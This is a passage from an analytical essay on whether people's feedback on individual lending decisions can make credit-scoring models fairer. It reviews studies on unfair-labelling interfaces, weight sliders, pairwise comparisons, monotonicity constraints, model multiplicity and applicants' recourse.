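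The separate models for each participant had more mixed results. On average, the approval ratio for age worsened by 6–7%, while the average odds difference for age improved by 5–7%. Depending on which chart they watched, participants might have thought the model was improving or wanted to undo the change.

Participants may not have been trying to close these gaps. Before the study began, the researchers asked them how they would judge fairness in lending. Thirty-one of the 66 said people should be treated the same whether or not they belong to a legally protected group, and 25 said protected groups should not be disproportionately disadvantaged. Someone with the first view might object to any use of gender, even one that raised women's approval rate. The researchers therefore also measured how often a decision stayed the same when they changed only the applicant's gender, age or marital status.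 In the pooled models, this rate changed by less than 2%.

The two studies used different training data and starting models, and the researchers did not randomly assign participants between them. The results therefore cannot show that seeing the effects made feedback worse. Time pressure is another possible cause, since 21 participants found the interface complex or confusing, and 17 complained of too much information or too little time. The researchers recommend allowing at least an hour.

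They nevertheless conclude that marking unfair decisions and adjusting weights "seems to work". This is true in that people without training could use the tools and their feedback changed the model. But a lender could not have predicted from these studies which gaps would shrink. For gender, the approval ratio rose slightly in one study and fell in the other.

### What an "unfair" label can mean

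Suppose the model rejects Ben, who does not own a car, and a participant marks the decision as unfair. She could have any of several complaints, and each would require a different change.

| Why the participant objects | What would answer the objection |
|---|---|
| Ben can afford the loan | approve Ben |
| Owning a car should not matter | remove that input for every applicant |
| Debt payments count for too much | reduce that weight for every applicant |
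| A similar applicant got the loan | treat the two alike, by approving both or rejecting both |
| Ben had no chance to correct his file | change the procedure |

Taka and colleagues' labelling method treats every one of these as the first, so it adds Ben to the training data as someone the model should approve. If the participant was complaining about the car, the model now has an extra example of an approved applicant who spends half his income on debt payments and has a two-year credit history. Retraining might make the model more lenient towards high debts, although she never objected to how it treated debt, while it keeps using car ownership.

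After this step, the training data also mixes two kinds of information that the model cannot distinguish. One row is labeled "approve" because a borrower repaid, and another because someone disliked a rejection.

The sliders give some idea of what participants had in mind. In the first study, 49 people changed at least one weight. Thirty-nine of them changed the weight of car ownership, cutting it by 63% on average, while 28 changed the weight of gender and 23 changed that of age. A standard fairness audit would not have covered car ownership, because the law does not protect people without cars. Participants may have thought car ownership was irrelevant to repayment, penalized people for being poor, or had too much influence on the decision. These explanations would lead to different rules, and the slider settings do not distinguish between them.

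Participants did not always want the model to ignore protected characteristics. On average, they cut the weight of gender by 73% but raised the weight of age by 63% and marital status by 134%. A few large changes could account for these averages. Participants also sharply raised the weights of income and property ownership, which suggests that many were thinking about whether applicants could afford the loan.

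The weights controlled the model less directly than participants probably assumed. The researchers passed them to a setting in XGBoost, the boosted-tree software, that affects how likely the program is to consider an input when it builds trees from a sample of the inputs. The setting doesn't fix how much the input counts in a decision, or in which direction. Halving the weight of car ownership therefore didn't necessarily halve its effect on a decision, whereas halving its points in a points table would.

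The features people adjusted also varied with what they saw on the screen. In the second study, which displayed charts for age, gender and marital status, 44 of the 66 participants changed the weight of age and only 28 changed the weight of car ownership.

Studies that asked people to explain their judgements confirm that "unfair" has several meanings in credit. For *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) spent nearly two hours with each of 30 people who had no AI training. They wanted to study judgements about outcomes, but four participants cared instead about whether the model used the right information to measure ability to repay. Three others judged outcomes but also wanted the model to exclude inputs such as gender or whether the applicant had a telephone. The researchers could set those answers aside because they had heard the reasoning, which labels alone would not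 have given them. Of the 26 people who judged outcomes, ten changed their priorities during the session, so a label given in the first ten minutes might not match the same person's view an hour later.

In a follow-up study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) helped 18 people turn their ideas about fair credit ratings into measurable criteria. The participants produced 47 criteria, 18 of which concerned the inputs and how much they should count, rather than the decisions. Ten of those 18 criteria ruled out certain inputs entirely. Others were more complex. For example, one participant would allow gender and age in the data but give them no influence, and wanted credit history to count most. Someone with that view could find nothing wrong with most individual decisions.

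Taka and colleagues doubt that it helps to ask whether a participant was judging fairness or correctness, because the distinction prioritizes outcomes over procedures. Their position is reasonable for a researcher who wants to hear every kind of complaint, but harder to defend for a developer who has to retrain a model, because reversing the decision is the right response to only some complaints.

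### Individual and pooled feedback

A lender might hope that individual mistakes cancel out when enough people take part. The best support for this comes from *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2021), which is separate from Nakao's workshops with Italian bank staff. The researchers held workshops with 12 people in the US, the UK and Japan who had applied for loans, and used their suggestions to design an interface. They then recruited participants online and analysed feedback from 388 of them, who spent 20 minutes examining a model's decisions on 300 applications.

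The model was a logistic regression that the researchers had trained on a financial firm's past decisions. It approved foreigners at 0.718 times the rate of citizens, a wider gap than in the firm's own decisions, where the ratio was 0.854. Nobody told the participants about the gap, but their labels partly reflected it. On average, 24% of the labels on a foreigner's application were "unfair", compared with 16% for a citizen's.

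Retraining on the labels would still have been risky. About two-thirds of the 2,637 "unfair" labels were on approvals, mostly of citizens. Flipping these outcomes, as Taka and colleagues did, would have turned far more approvals into rejections than rejections into approvals. This could have narrowed the gap between citizens and foreigners, but largely by refusing loans to citizens.

Nakao and colleagues instead used the weights that participants suggested. When they combined the suggestions of the 230 people who had made any, the approval ratio rose from 0.718 to 0.814. When they applied each person's suggestions separately, exactly half of the 230 sets improved the ratio, to an average of 0.91, and the other half worsened it, to an average of 0.63.

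The two halves did not differ significantly in the weight they gave to nationality, but they differed more in the weights they gave to the applicant's credit risk level and the type of loan. Participants could therefore have narrowed or widened the gap by accident. A lender that saw the ratio improve would not know whether people had objected to the treatment of foreigners or were responding to the type of loan.

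The pooled result is also not a lending rule. The researchers averaged the suggested weights separately for each application and kept the original weights where nobody had suggested a change. If several participants reduced the weight of credit history on Ben's application but nobody opened Dev's, the system would score the two applications with different weights. It would also have no adjusted weights for someone who applied the next day. A lending rule would need one set of weights for everybody, and the ratio of 0.814 does not show how such a rule would perform.

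Pooling feedback also cancels out errors only when they point in different directions. If most participants undervalued applicants with foreign job histories, an average would keep that error. The participants were also unrepresentative of borrowers in general. Of the 388, 345 came from Europe, and more than half had some experience of programming, AI or statistics.

The researchers also looked for cultural differences, using the scores that Geert Hofstede's framework assigns to whole countries. Participants from countries with high "uncertainty avoidance" (low tolerance for ambiguity) marked an average of 7.4 decisions as unfair, compared with 4.5 for other participants. Those from countries with high "indulgence" (freedom to enjoy life) marked fewer than the rest. Feedback from every cultural group raised the approval ratio for foreigners, to between 0.79 and 0.89.

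This is weak evidence about culture because the researchers gave everyone from a country the same score, most of the countries were European, and some of their many comparisons would probably show a difference by chance. Still, it gives a lender another reason to expect different feedback from different panels.

### Dividing money between two borrowers

Even when people see the same repayment information, their judgements can depend on who the borrowers are. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019) told participants about two people who each wanted $50,000 to start a business, and a loan officer with only $50,000 to lend. Participants rated three ways of dividing the money from 1 (not fair at all) to 9 (completely fair): everything to the borrower with the higher repayment rate, an equal split, and a split in proportion to the repayment rates. With rates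 of 70% and 40%, the proportional split gives the borrowers about $31,800 and $18,200.

In the first experiment, 200 US workers on Mechanical Turk each saw one of four pairs of repayment rates and learned nothing else about the borrowers. They rated the proportional split as fairer than the equal split for all four pairs. They also preferred it to giving everything to the borrower with the higher rate when the rates were 55% and 50% or 70% and 40%. When the rates were 90% and 10% or 100% and 20%, their ratings of those two options did not differ significantly.

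The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,800 other people, this time specifying that both borrowers were men, one black and one white. The proportional split remained the most popular option overall, but race appeared to affect how participants rated the other two options relative to each other.

| Repayment rates | Fairer option when the stronger borrower was white | Fairer option when the stronger borrower was black |
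|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | equal split | equal split |
| 70% and 40% | equal split | no significant difference |
| 90% and 10% | no significant difference | everything to the stronger borrower |
| 100% and 20% | no significant difference | everything to the stronger borrower |

Participants seemed more willing to give a black borrower the full benefit of a better record, which Saxena and colleagues interpret as some support for affirmative action. The pattern appears in three of the four pairs, but finding a significant result for one race and a non-significant one for the other does not establish that the effect differs by race. Establishing that would require testing the difference directly.

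If the effect is real, it is a problem for anyone who trains a rule on such ratings. If raters see race, a model trained on their ratings could treat the same repayment record differently according to race, which Regulation B forbids. If the developer hides race, raters who want to correct for past discrimination can't express that. Either way, the developer settles a disputed question about the rule before anyone gives feedback.

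The popularity of the proportional split does not identify a single principle either, because three principles permit it. The researchers chose it because it follows from a definition under which people receive money in proportion to their merit. It is also compatible with never favouring the weaker borrower, and with treating similar people similarly, given a suitable measure of similarity. These principles could lead to different divisions for other borrowers.

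Participants also could not refuse both loans. The lender described earlier, which breaks even at a default risk of just under 12%, would refuse both borrowers in the first two pairs and lend only to the stronger one in the others, so it would never choose the division that participants liked best. Most lenders do not split a fixed sum between two people, and someone who needs $50,000 to open a shop may have little use for $18,200.

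### Would a better interface produce better feedback?

Defenders of this approach can reply that the experiments tested poor tools, since participants had 20 minutes to understand an unfamiliar model and many felt overwhelmed. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) lends this reply some support. In that study, 48 people decided synthetic parole cases alone, with an AI system's recommendations, and with recommendations plus explanations about fairness. The explanations made their decisions fairer. But these participants were making the decisions themselves, so the result does not show that a model trained on their feedback would be fairer.

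In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what a good interface can achieve. They spent months working with staff at a recruitment company to design a dashboard that showed how a simulated job-matching system treated different groups. They then gave it to 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. Each participant chose a characteristic, and 42 of the 70 correctly named the group that fared worst on it.

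Few participants understood the measures behind the display. The median score on a test of understanding was 40% before they used the dashboard and 43% afterwards. Neither test scores nor confidence predicted who would find the worst-treated group, but time spent on the task did. Participants already familiar with fairness metrics felt they understood the dashboard better but scored little or no better on the test. A clear display can therefore help people notice a gap without enabling them to say what should replace the rule.

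Later studies have mostly changed the task instead of repeating it, so the main findings have little independent support. Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow co-authored the studies by Taka, Nakao and Verheyden and both studies by Luo. A good way to test the interface argument would be to give all participants the same model and randomly assign half to label decisions and half to label them and give a reason. Researchers could then retrain the model separately on each group's feedback and check on new applications whether the changes matched what participants had wanted.

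Asking for reasons would probably help, but the lender would then be collecting requirements for the whole decision rule. For example, if the participant who objected to Ben's rejection could write "owning a car should not count", the lender could stop using car ownership for every applicant and verify that it had done so.

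## Can comparisons secure consistent treatment?

Marking Ben's rejection as unfair doesn't specify what the lender should have done instead, but if a rater compares Ben with another applicant, the lender's treatment of that applicant provides a standard. Feedback on decisions should therefore work better for consistency than for most other things people want from a lender.

But people who ask for consistent treatment may be making any of four demands:

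- The lender should treat similar applicants alike.
- It should never treat someone worse for having a better record.
- It should treat groups, such as men and women, equally.
- It should give the same answer next month, and the answer should not depend on which of several equally accurate models it happens to use.

A rule can meet some of these demands and fail others. Suppose a new applicant, Eli, spends 35% of his income on debt payments and opened his oldest account two years ago. Chloe also spends 35%, but her oldest account is six years old. Rule B, which requires an account at least five years old, approves Chloe and rejects Eli. It never penalises anyone for having an older account, and it will treat the same record the same way next month. But if Eli and Chloe count as similar, it fails to treat similar applicants alike.

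### Similar applicants

Comparisons suit the demand for consistent treatment best, because one pair of decisions can be enough to show a breach. A rater who thinks the lender should treat Eli at least as well as Chloe can say so without knowing anything about the model, and Jung's method turns her answer directly into a constraint.

Her answer depends on whether she thinks Chloe's four extra years of credit history matter. Someone who takes a long history as a sign of reliability will see nothing wrong with Rule B, while someone who thinks it mostly reflects a person's age, or when they arrived in the country, will call the rule inconsistent. Both believe in treating similar applicants alike, but they disagree about which applicants are similar.

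Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021), in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework*, designed a method that allows for this disagreement. They asked each participant 55 questions about fictional criminal defendants. Some questions were about which features could justify different outcomes. In others, participants chose which of two defendants deserved more lenient treatment or would benefit more from the decision. The researchers then fitted a separate definition of fairness to each person's answers and tried two ways of combining these into a single definition. Although the method relies mostly on comparing pairs, its questions about features are direct questions about the rule.

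Even if people agreed about which differences matter, there would still be a problem at the cut-off. Suppose 26 applicants have identical records, except that their debt payments run from 30% to 55% of income in steps of one percentage point. Most raters would call any two neighbours, one point apart, similar. Rule A approves the applicant at 40% and rejects the one at 41%, so raters would object to that pair of decisions. But if the lender must treat every two neighbours the same, it must give all 26 applicants the same decision, including those at 30% and 55%. The lender can make the change less abrupt, perhaps by raising the interest rate gradually, but any rule that approves some of these applicants and rejects others will give at least two neighbours different decisions.

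There are also too many pairs to judge, since n applicants form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 49,995,000 for 10,000 applicants. The students in Jung's study judged 50 pairs each, so the lender would need about a million raters at that rate. It could instead ask about a random sample of pairs, and Jung's guarantee would extend the average result to new pairs. But an average allows exceptions, so Eli could still be one.

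### A better record

Suppose people agree that more income should never lower an applicant's score. To test this with comparisons, a lender needs pairs of applicants who differ only in income. Such pairs almost never occur among real applicants, but the lender could invent them. If incomes run from $0 to $200,000 in whole dollars, comparing each income with the next one up takes 200,000 pairs for each combination of the other inputs. With nine other inputs that can each take ten values, there are a billion combinations and 200 trillion pairs.

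A single requirement covers them all. Let s(x, r) be the score of an applicant with income x, where r stands for the rest of the record. The lender requires that

s(x′, r) ≥ s(x, r) whenever x′ > x, for every r

A *monotonicity constraint* allows a score to move in only one direction as an input rises. In a points table, anyone can check it for income by reading down the income column. For boosted trees, standard software can enforce it during training by restricting how each tree splits applicants and what values it assigns to them. If the score cannot fall as income rises and the cut-off stays the same, a lender that would approve someone on $40,000 will also approve the same person on $41,000.

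A credit model may not consistently rate worse payment records as riskier unless its developer constrains it to. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) found that an unconstrained model trained on Taiwanese credit card data sometimes lowered its estimate of risk as payment delays got longer, and that adding a constraint fixed this.

Koklev measured how much such constraints reduce predictive performance on five public datasets with three software packages. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The constraints lowered AUC by 2.9% at most, and by no more than about 0.2% on the two largest datasets. The drop was largest in data on Polish companies, where Koklev constrained 41 of 64 inputs and had only about 10,500 records. On that dataset, a standard measure of error in the predicted probabilities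 also rose by about 13%. A lender with many customers and a few well-chosen constraints would probably lose very little predictive performance.

The constraints must be set in the right direction. When Koklev deliberately reversed them, AUC fell by an average of 8.6%, compared with 0.9% for the correct directions in the same software. Koklev recommends leaving an input unconstrained if its effect is ambiguous, as it often is for age. A lender should therefore check a proposed constraint against repayment data, however popular it is. Comparisons might suggest constraints to try, but a person who can state a rule such as "more income should never hurt" doesn't need to compare pairs of cases to express it.

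A monotonicity constraint also guarantees less than an applicant might think, because it applies only when the rest of the record stays the same. If Eli moves to a better-paid job, his income rises but his time in the job drops to zero, so his score could fall without breaching the constraint. To prevent that, the lender would need a separate requirement about job changes.

### Groups

Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from one group and 50% from another. If someone picks one applicant at random from each group, the four possible results have these probabilities:

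| | Second group's member approved | Second group's member rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First group's member approved | 30% | 30% |
| First group's member rejected | 20% | 20% |

No single pair reveals the gap. A lender that approved 50% of both groups would produce all four results too, each in a quarter of pairs. The gap appears only when someone counts. The first group's member is the only one approved in 30% of pairs and the second group's member in 20%, and the difference of 10 percentage points is exactly the gap in approval rates. This holds for any two rates p₁ and p₂, because

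p₁(1 − p₂) − p₂(1 − p₁) = p₁ − p₂

Estimating the gap between two groups' approval rates precisely takes many random pairs. With 100 pairs, the estimate would usually fall within about 14 percentage points of the true gap, which is too imprecise to tell a gap of 10 points from none. With 1,000 pairs, it would usually fall within about 4 points. A lender that knows applicants' groups can skip the pairs and subtract one group's approval rate from the other's.

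A gap does not by itself show that the lender is treating a group unfairly, because in every pair where the lender approved only the first group's member, that person might have had the better record. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of approval ratios in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* and use a different test. They argue that if a lender's prices accurately reflect risk, its loans to different groups should be about equally profitable.

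They applied the test to 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform had made in 2019, estimating borrowers' race and sex mainly from their names. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3–8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The researchers traced the differences to errors in risk estimates, which were too high for women and too low for Black borrowers. The platform withheld its own risk scores, so they reached this conclusion using a model they trained on the same inputs. A woman who paid too much could not have discovered this from her own loan or by comparing it with one man's.

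The researchers could correct the errors by adding race and sex to the model, but US law forbids lenders to do this. Adding them would also conflict with treating similar applicants alike. Suppose a man and a woman have identical records, and a model that ignores sex gives both a 10% risk of default. If 12% of men with that record default and only 8% of women, the women pay too much. Including sex in the model would make prices accurate for both groups, but the man would then pay more than a woman with the same record. A rater who compared the two would probably object, without knowing that acting on her objection would make women as a group pay too much.

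### The same answer from another model

Rules A and B gave the same decisions for Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, but they disagree about Eli, whose debts are low enough for Rule A but whose credit history is too short for Rule B. Rule A rejects another applicant, Fay, because she spends half her income on debt payments, while Rule B approves her because she has a ten-year-old account. If Eli and Fay would both repay, each rule wrongly rejects one of them, so the rules are equally accurate on these two applicants. Repayment records then give the lender no reason to prefer either rule, yet its choice determines which of them gets a loan.

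Equally accurate models can produce different results for the same person, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that someone refused a loan may have grounds to question the decision if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

Two models' accuracy is a poor guide to how often they disagree. Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, give the example of a 90% accurate model and a 91% accurate one. Out of 100 people, the second model might correct one of the first model's ten mistakes and repeat the other nine, so that they disagree about one person. Or its nine mistakes might all be about people the first model got right, and they would disagree about 19.

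Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, measured disagreement between models on nine public datasets, most of them about credit. For each dataset, Cavus trained up to 20 models and kept those whose AUC was within 5% of the best. Among people with the more common outcome, usually repayment, an average of 6.2% of the other models disagreed with the best one, compared with 13.8% among people with the rarer outcome, usually default. Disagreement was close to zero where the models were very confident and reached 50–80% near the cut-off, so it mostly affects borderline applicants.

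These figures may overstate the problem for lenders. If the best model has an AUC of 0.90, Cavus's tolerance also accepts one with an AUC of 0.855, which a lender might well consider worse. Cavus also used a cut-off of 50%, while the lender described earlier rejects anyone with a default risk above about 12%. Adjusting the models so that their probabilities matched observed frequencies cut disagreement to about 2% and 8–10% for the two outcomes, although it increased disagreement in two small datasets. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) also concludes that multiplicity may be much less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, because many good models can still make mostly the same predictions.

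Group fairness metrics can miss this kind of arbitrariness. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained models on different random samples of the COMPAS data and calculated how often two of them would agree about each defendant. If 90 of 100 models predict that someone will reoffend, two models picked at random agree about 82% of the time. If the models split evenly, two agree only about half the time, so the prediction is effectively a coin toss. One common type of model produced predictions this arbitrary for nearly a quarter of defendants, even though average error rates differed little between racial groups.

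A rater who sees the decisions of only one model cannot detect multiplicity, but her comparisons can help a lender choose between models. If a panel says the lender should treat Eli at least as well as Fay, only Rule A complies. The lender could then choose Rule A without losing accuracy on these applicants. It would first have to look for alternative models, but this need not take much work. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) finds that a small, varied set of models can closely approximate the amount of disagreement among roughly two million models.

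Comparing decisions cannot distinguish between models that reach the same decisions in different ways. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everyone in the data, although gender influenced one and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. No feedback on those decisions could distinguish the two models, so a lender that wants to exclude gender has to check the inputs.

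### What people think of multiplicity

In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) explained to 358 people in the US that equally good AI systems can disagree. They gave each person one of eight scenarios, such as a tax audit or tumour detection, none of which involved a loan. Participants rated the fairness of an AI system before and after learning that a second, equally good system often disagreed with it. Their overall ratings did not change significantly.

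Participants did care about what should happen when the two systems disagreed. Repeatedly given two ways to settle such cases, they chose a human expert 79.5% of the time when that was an option, and a random decision only 27.9% of the time when that was an option. They also generally disliked using the original system's answer, which is the usual practice. Their dislike of chance is awkward for Jung's method, which can produce a rule that approves people with some probability.

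The researchers did not tell participants that the systems disagreed about them personally. They suspect people who were told this would give lower fairness ratings, which is plausible given how much players in Gemalmaz and Yin's lending game responded to their own prospects.

### The same answer next month

Lenders retrain their models as new repayment records arrive, which can also change decisions about people whose own records haven't changed. Watson-Daniels and colleagues simulated such updates by training one neural network on part of a dataset and another on all of it. The table shows how many predictions differed between the two.

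| Data | Update from half the data to all of it | Update from 95% of the data to all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| US mortgages | 4.2% | 0.7% |

At a rate of 2.9%, a small model update would change the answer for 2,900 of every 100,000 applicants. A rater would notice only if she saw both models' answers to the same application, and even then she couldn't tell from the application which answer was right.

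A lender that never updates its model avoids these changes but lends to more people who cannot repay. *PDx* (2025) reports that a regularly updated model for peer-to-peer loans caught 2.2% more defaulters a year after launch, and one for car loans caught 9.2% more bad loans. A better aim is to limit unnecessary changes. Before releasing an update, the lender can run the old and new models on the same applicants and count how many answers differ. It can also predict many of the changes. In Watson-Daniels and colleagues' credit data, equally good versions of the old model already disagreed on 85% of the predictions that changed after the small update.

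### Inconsistent human judges

Meyer's participants wanted human experts to settle disputed cases, but experts also disagree with one another and with themselves. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which pathologists assessed the same biopsies twice and their two assessments correlated at only 0.61. In another study, software experts' estimates of how long the same task would take varied by 71%.

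Under Jung's constraints, a few careless, inconsistent answers from raters can force the lender to ignore real differences between applicants. Suppose raters say the lender should treat Ana at least as well as Chloe, Chloe at least as well as Dev, and Dev at least as well as Ana. The lender can satisfy all three constraints exactly only by giving Ana, Chloe and Dev the same chance of approval.

If the errors are random, asking more people about each pair will reduce them. If all raters would give the same answer on reflection, and each has an 80% chance of giving it when asked, a majority of five will give it 94% of the time. But a lender that can afford 1,000 answers can then ask about only 200 pairs instead of 1,000. Collecting the answers in a different week might also produce a different rule, which would make the lender's decisions less stable.

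Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested ways to make judgements more consistent by having 643 people each estimate the prices of the same 30 New York apartments and then review their estimates. Reviewing them one at a time, or in randomly chosen pairs, did not bring people's estimates significantly closer together. Other participants reviewed pairs that they had put in the opposite order from most people, which moved their estimates about $26,000 per apartment closer to the average. Seeing a model's price estimates had a much larger effect, about $122,000.

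Pairs chosen this way could help a lender's raters correct careless answers. But they also push raters towards the majority view, so if most raters were too harsh on gig workers, the panel would become more consistently harsh. The participants' first estimates of apartment prices were generally too low, and listing prices can expose a shared mistake like that, but questions of fairness have no equivalent check. A lender would also have to keep the chosen pairs separate from the random ones that Jung's guarantee requires.

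### Sampling and counting comparisons

Defenders of comparisons can rightly reply that a lender can measure consistency by sampling pairs of applicants and counting the results, without judging every pair or spotting a group gap in a single pair. The count of one-sided approvals measures the group gap, and a random sample can also put an upper limit on how common other breaches are. If a lender checks 1,000 random pairs and finds no breach, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all pairs contain one. With 10,000 applicants, there could still be about 150,000 pairs that contain a breach.

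Counting is more informative when the auditor constructs the pairs. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) describes an audit of lending decisions by groups of language-model agents, which played roles such as credit analyst and risk officer. The auditors created 6,000 versions of credit applications for each of four set-ups. Within a matched set, they varied cues about the applicant but kept the income, amount requested and other financial details the same. The approval gap for minority applicants ranged from −1.8 to +3.7 percentage points. At 3.7 points, a person would have to compare 27 matched pairs, on average, to find one more approval for one group than for the other. The agents also investigated minority applicants more often, by up to 3.18 points, which a comparison of approvals alone would not have shown.

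For both kinds of count, the auditor records what the rule did and gets a number that describes the whole rule, without needing anyone's opinion about an individual pair. People use their judgement before and after the count, to decide what to measure and how much is too much. When participants in the study by Luo and colleagues assessed outcomes, they had to choose which features to protect, which metric to use, and what threshold to set.

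A lender that trains its model only on raters' answers never uses the gap in approval rates. In the example with approval rates of 60% and 50%, raters could look at thousands of pairs and accept every decision, because the approved applicant always had the better record. The trained rule would then keep the 10-point gap. If people who saw the gap thought it was too large, the lender would have to add a limit to the rule, such as a maximum gap of five points, and check that its decisions as a whole stayed within it.

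## Can comparisons secure recourse for rejected applicants?

A rejected applicant may accept that the lender treated everyone alike and still want to know how to get the loan next time. Recourse is an applicant's ability to get approved later by making changes they can manage. Comparing decisions can hide differences in recourse. Two rejected applicants have received the same decision, even if one could qualify within a month and the other never could.

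### The least costly change that leads to approval

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned recourse into an optimisation problem. Let x be an applicant's data, f the lender's rule, and a a set of changes to the data. The task is to find the a that

minimises cost(a; x)

subject to f(x + a) = approve, with a in A(x)

Here A(x) is the set of changes feasible for this applicant, and the cost measures how hard each one is. A solution to the problem is the applicant's easiest way to get approved. If there is no solution, the rule gives her no recourse, and the lender will keep rejecting her as long as it uses that rule.

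The feasible set leaves out changes that nobody could make. An applicant can go from five credit cards to three, but not to half a card. She can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and she cannot change her place of birth.

Effort is harder to define, because the inputs have different units. Ustun and colleagues measure each change by how many percentiles it moves the applicant relative to other people. Suppose Ben's debt payments are 50% of his income, which is higher than for 80% of applicants. If cutting them to 40% would put him above only 60% of applicants, the change would count as 20 percentile points. One version of the measure scores a plan with several changes by its largest shift. Another gives more weight to shifts by people who already rank high, so raising income from the 90th to the 95th percentile counts as over six times as much effort as going from the 50th to the 55th.

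For rules that add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a cut-off, standard software can find the easiest change that would get an applicant approved, or prove that none exists. Without that proof, a search that finds no such change may have missed one. In the researchers' experiments, the software took less than a tenth of a second per applicant.

The changes that would improve an applicant's chances can differ from the reasons for the rejection. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) distinguishes two questions that a homeowner can ask after being refused a renovation loan: which factors led to the rejection, and how he can improve his chances. An answer to the second might be to accept a mortgage term of 20 years instead of 10, even if the term was not the main reason the bank refused him.

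### Changes that cause other changes

The basic formula adds a to x as if each input could change without affecting the others. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows how this can mislead an applicant. In its example, a lender approves people whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, for a total of $200,000. If only one input changes, she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

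But suppose that people in her position save 30% of their salary. A raise of $10,000 would then also add $3,000 to her balance, and she would qualify exactly:

85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000

Karimi and colleagues therefore look for the action that takes the least effort, after counting its effects on other inputs. They tested this on 50 rejected applicants in a German credit dataset. Suggestions that ignored such effects took 39% more effort on average for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree. One man could qualify by waiting a year and borrowing $800 less, while the older method's suggestion was to wait six years.

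These reductions depend on knowing how one input affects another. The researchers assumed which inputs influenced which and estimated the strength of each link from the data. If the applicant in their example saved only 10% of her raise, her total would reach $215,000, and the lender would reject her again.

The approach also identifies inputs that can change but that nobody can change directly, such as a credit score. Telling Ben to raise his score by 50 points gives him a target but doesn't specify what he should do to reach it.

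*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) makes a similar point about jobs. Moving to a better-paid job would reset an applicant's time in the job, as it would for Eli. If she stays and waits for a raise, her time in the job also grows, so she may qualify with a smaller increase in income than the lender stated. She might not know that time in the job counts, because the lender mentioned only income.

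They also question whether data can determine how hard one change is compared with another at all. A year in the same job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's records and $10,000 in another's. The two lenders could then recommend different changes to the same person in the same circumstances.

### Ben's recourse under the two rules

Rules A and B both approve Ana and Chloe and reject Ben and Dev. Raters can rate those four decisions and compare the applicants in all six pairs, but every answer will fit both rules equally well. Adding more raters would not help distinguish the rules, even if the raters never disagreed.

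For the people the lender rejects, however, the choice between the rules matters a great deal.

| | Under Rule A | Under Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | cut debt payments from 50% to 40% of income | wait three years |
| Dev | cut debt payments from 55% to 40% of income | wait two years |

Ben earns $3,000 a month and pays $1,500 towards debts, so he has to reduce his payments by $300. Suppose he pays $300 a month on a loan with $6,000 outstanding. He has $200 a month left after his living costs. If he adds that $200 to the regular payment, he can clear the loan in about a year, ignoring interest, and Rule A will approve him.

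Ben can't make his oldest account age faster, so whether Rule B gives him any recourse depends on whether waiting counts as an action. Ustun and colleagues treat age as fixed, while Karimi and colleagues let it increase but count the wait as a burden on the applicant. If Ben needs the money within a year, only Rule A offers him a route to it on either view.

Rule A is not better for everyone. Dev has to cut his debt payments by more, and if he could not get them down to 40% within two years, he would qualify sooner under Rule B.

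### Showing raters constructed applicants

The lender can easily break the tie between the rules by inventing an applicant, Gail, who spends 30% of her income on debt payments and opened her oldest account two years ago. Like Eli, she passes Rule A and fails Rule B, so comparing her with other applicants can show which rule raters prefer. A lender can search for applicants for whom its candidate rules give different results and show raters those cases first.

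Gail also has the record that Ben would have if he cut his debt payments to 30% tomorrow. Recourse under a fixed rule depends on how the rule treats altered versions of an applicant, so constructed cases can in principle show everything the rule contributes to recourse. The failure to separate Rules A and B therefore came from the choice of cases, and a lender that collects feedback only on real applications is responsible for that failure.

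But raters could judge only a few of these cases. Ten inputs with five possible values each give about 9.8 million versions of Ben, which only software could search.

Raters' answers about Gail may also have nothing to do with recourse. A rater might favour lending to Gail because her low debts make her a safe borrower, without thinking that every rejected applicant should have a way to qualify. The lender could not then infer from that rater's answer what to do about a different obstacle, such as a default that never leaves an applicant's file.

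Two further gaps remain, however many cases the lender constructs. Gail's record does not show whether Ben can reach the same position. Another applicant with exactly his data might spend the spare $200 a month on a sick parent, and would then need 20 months instead of 12 to clear the same loan. Raters who approve of the decision about Gail today also cannot tell whether the lender will still use Rule A when Ben reapplies.

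### Checking recourse for everyone the lender rejects

A lender can test recourse directly by solving the optimisation problem for each rejected applicant. Ustun and colleagues did this with data on 30,000 credit card customers, assuming that people could change only their education and their spending and payment patterns. They trained nine logistic regressions, varying how strongly the training favoured using fewer inputs.

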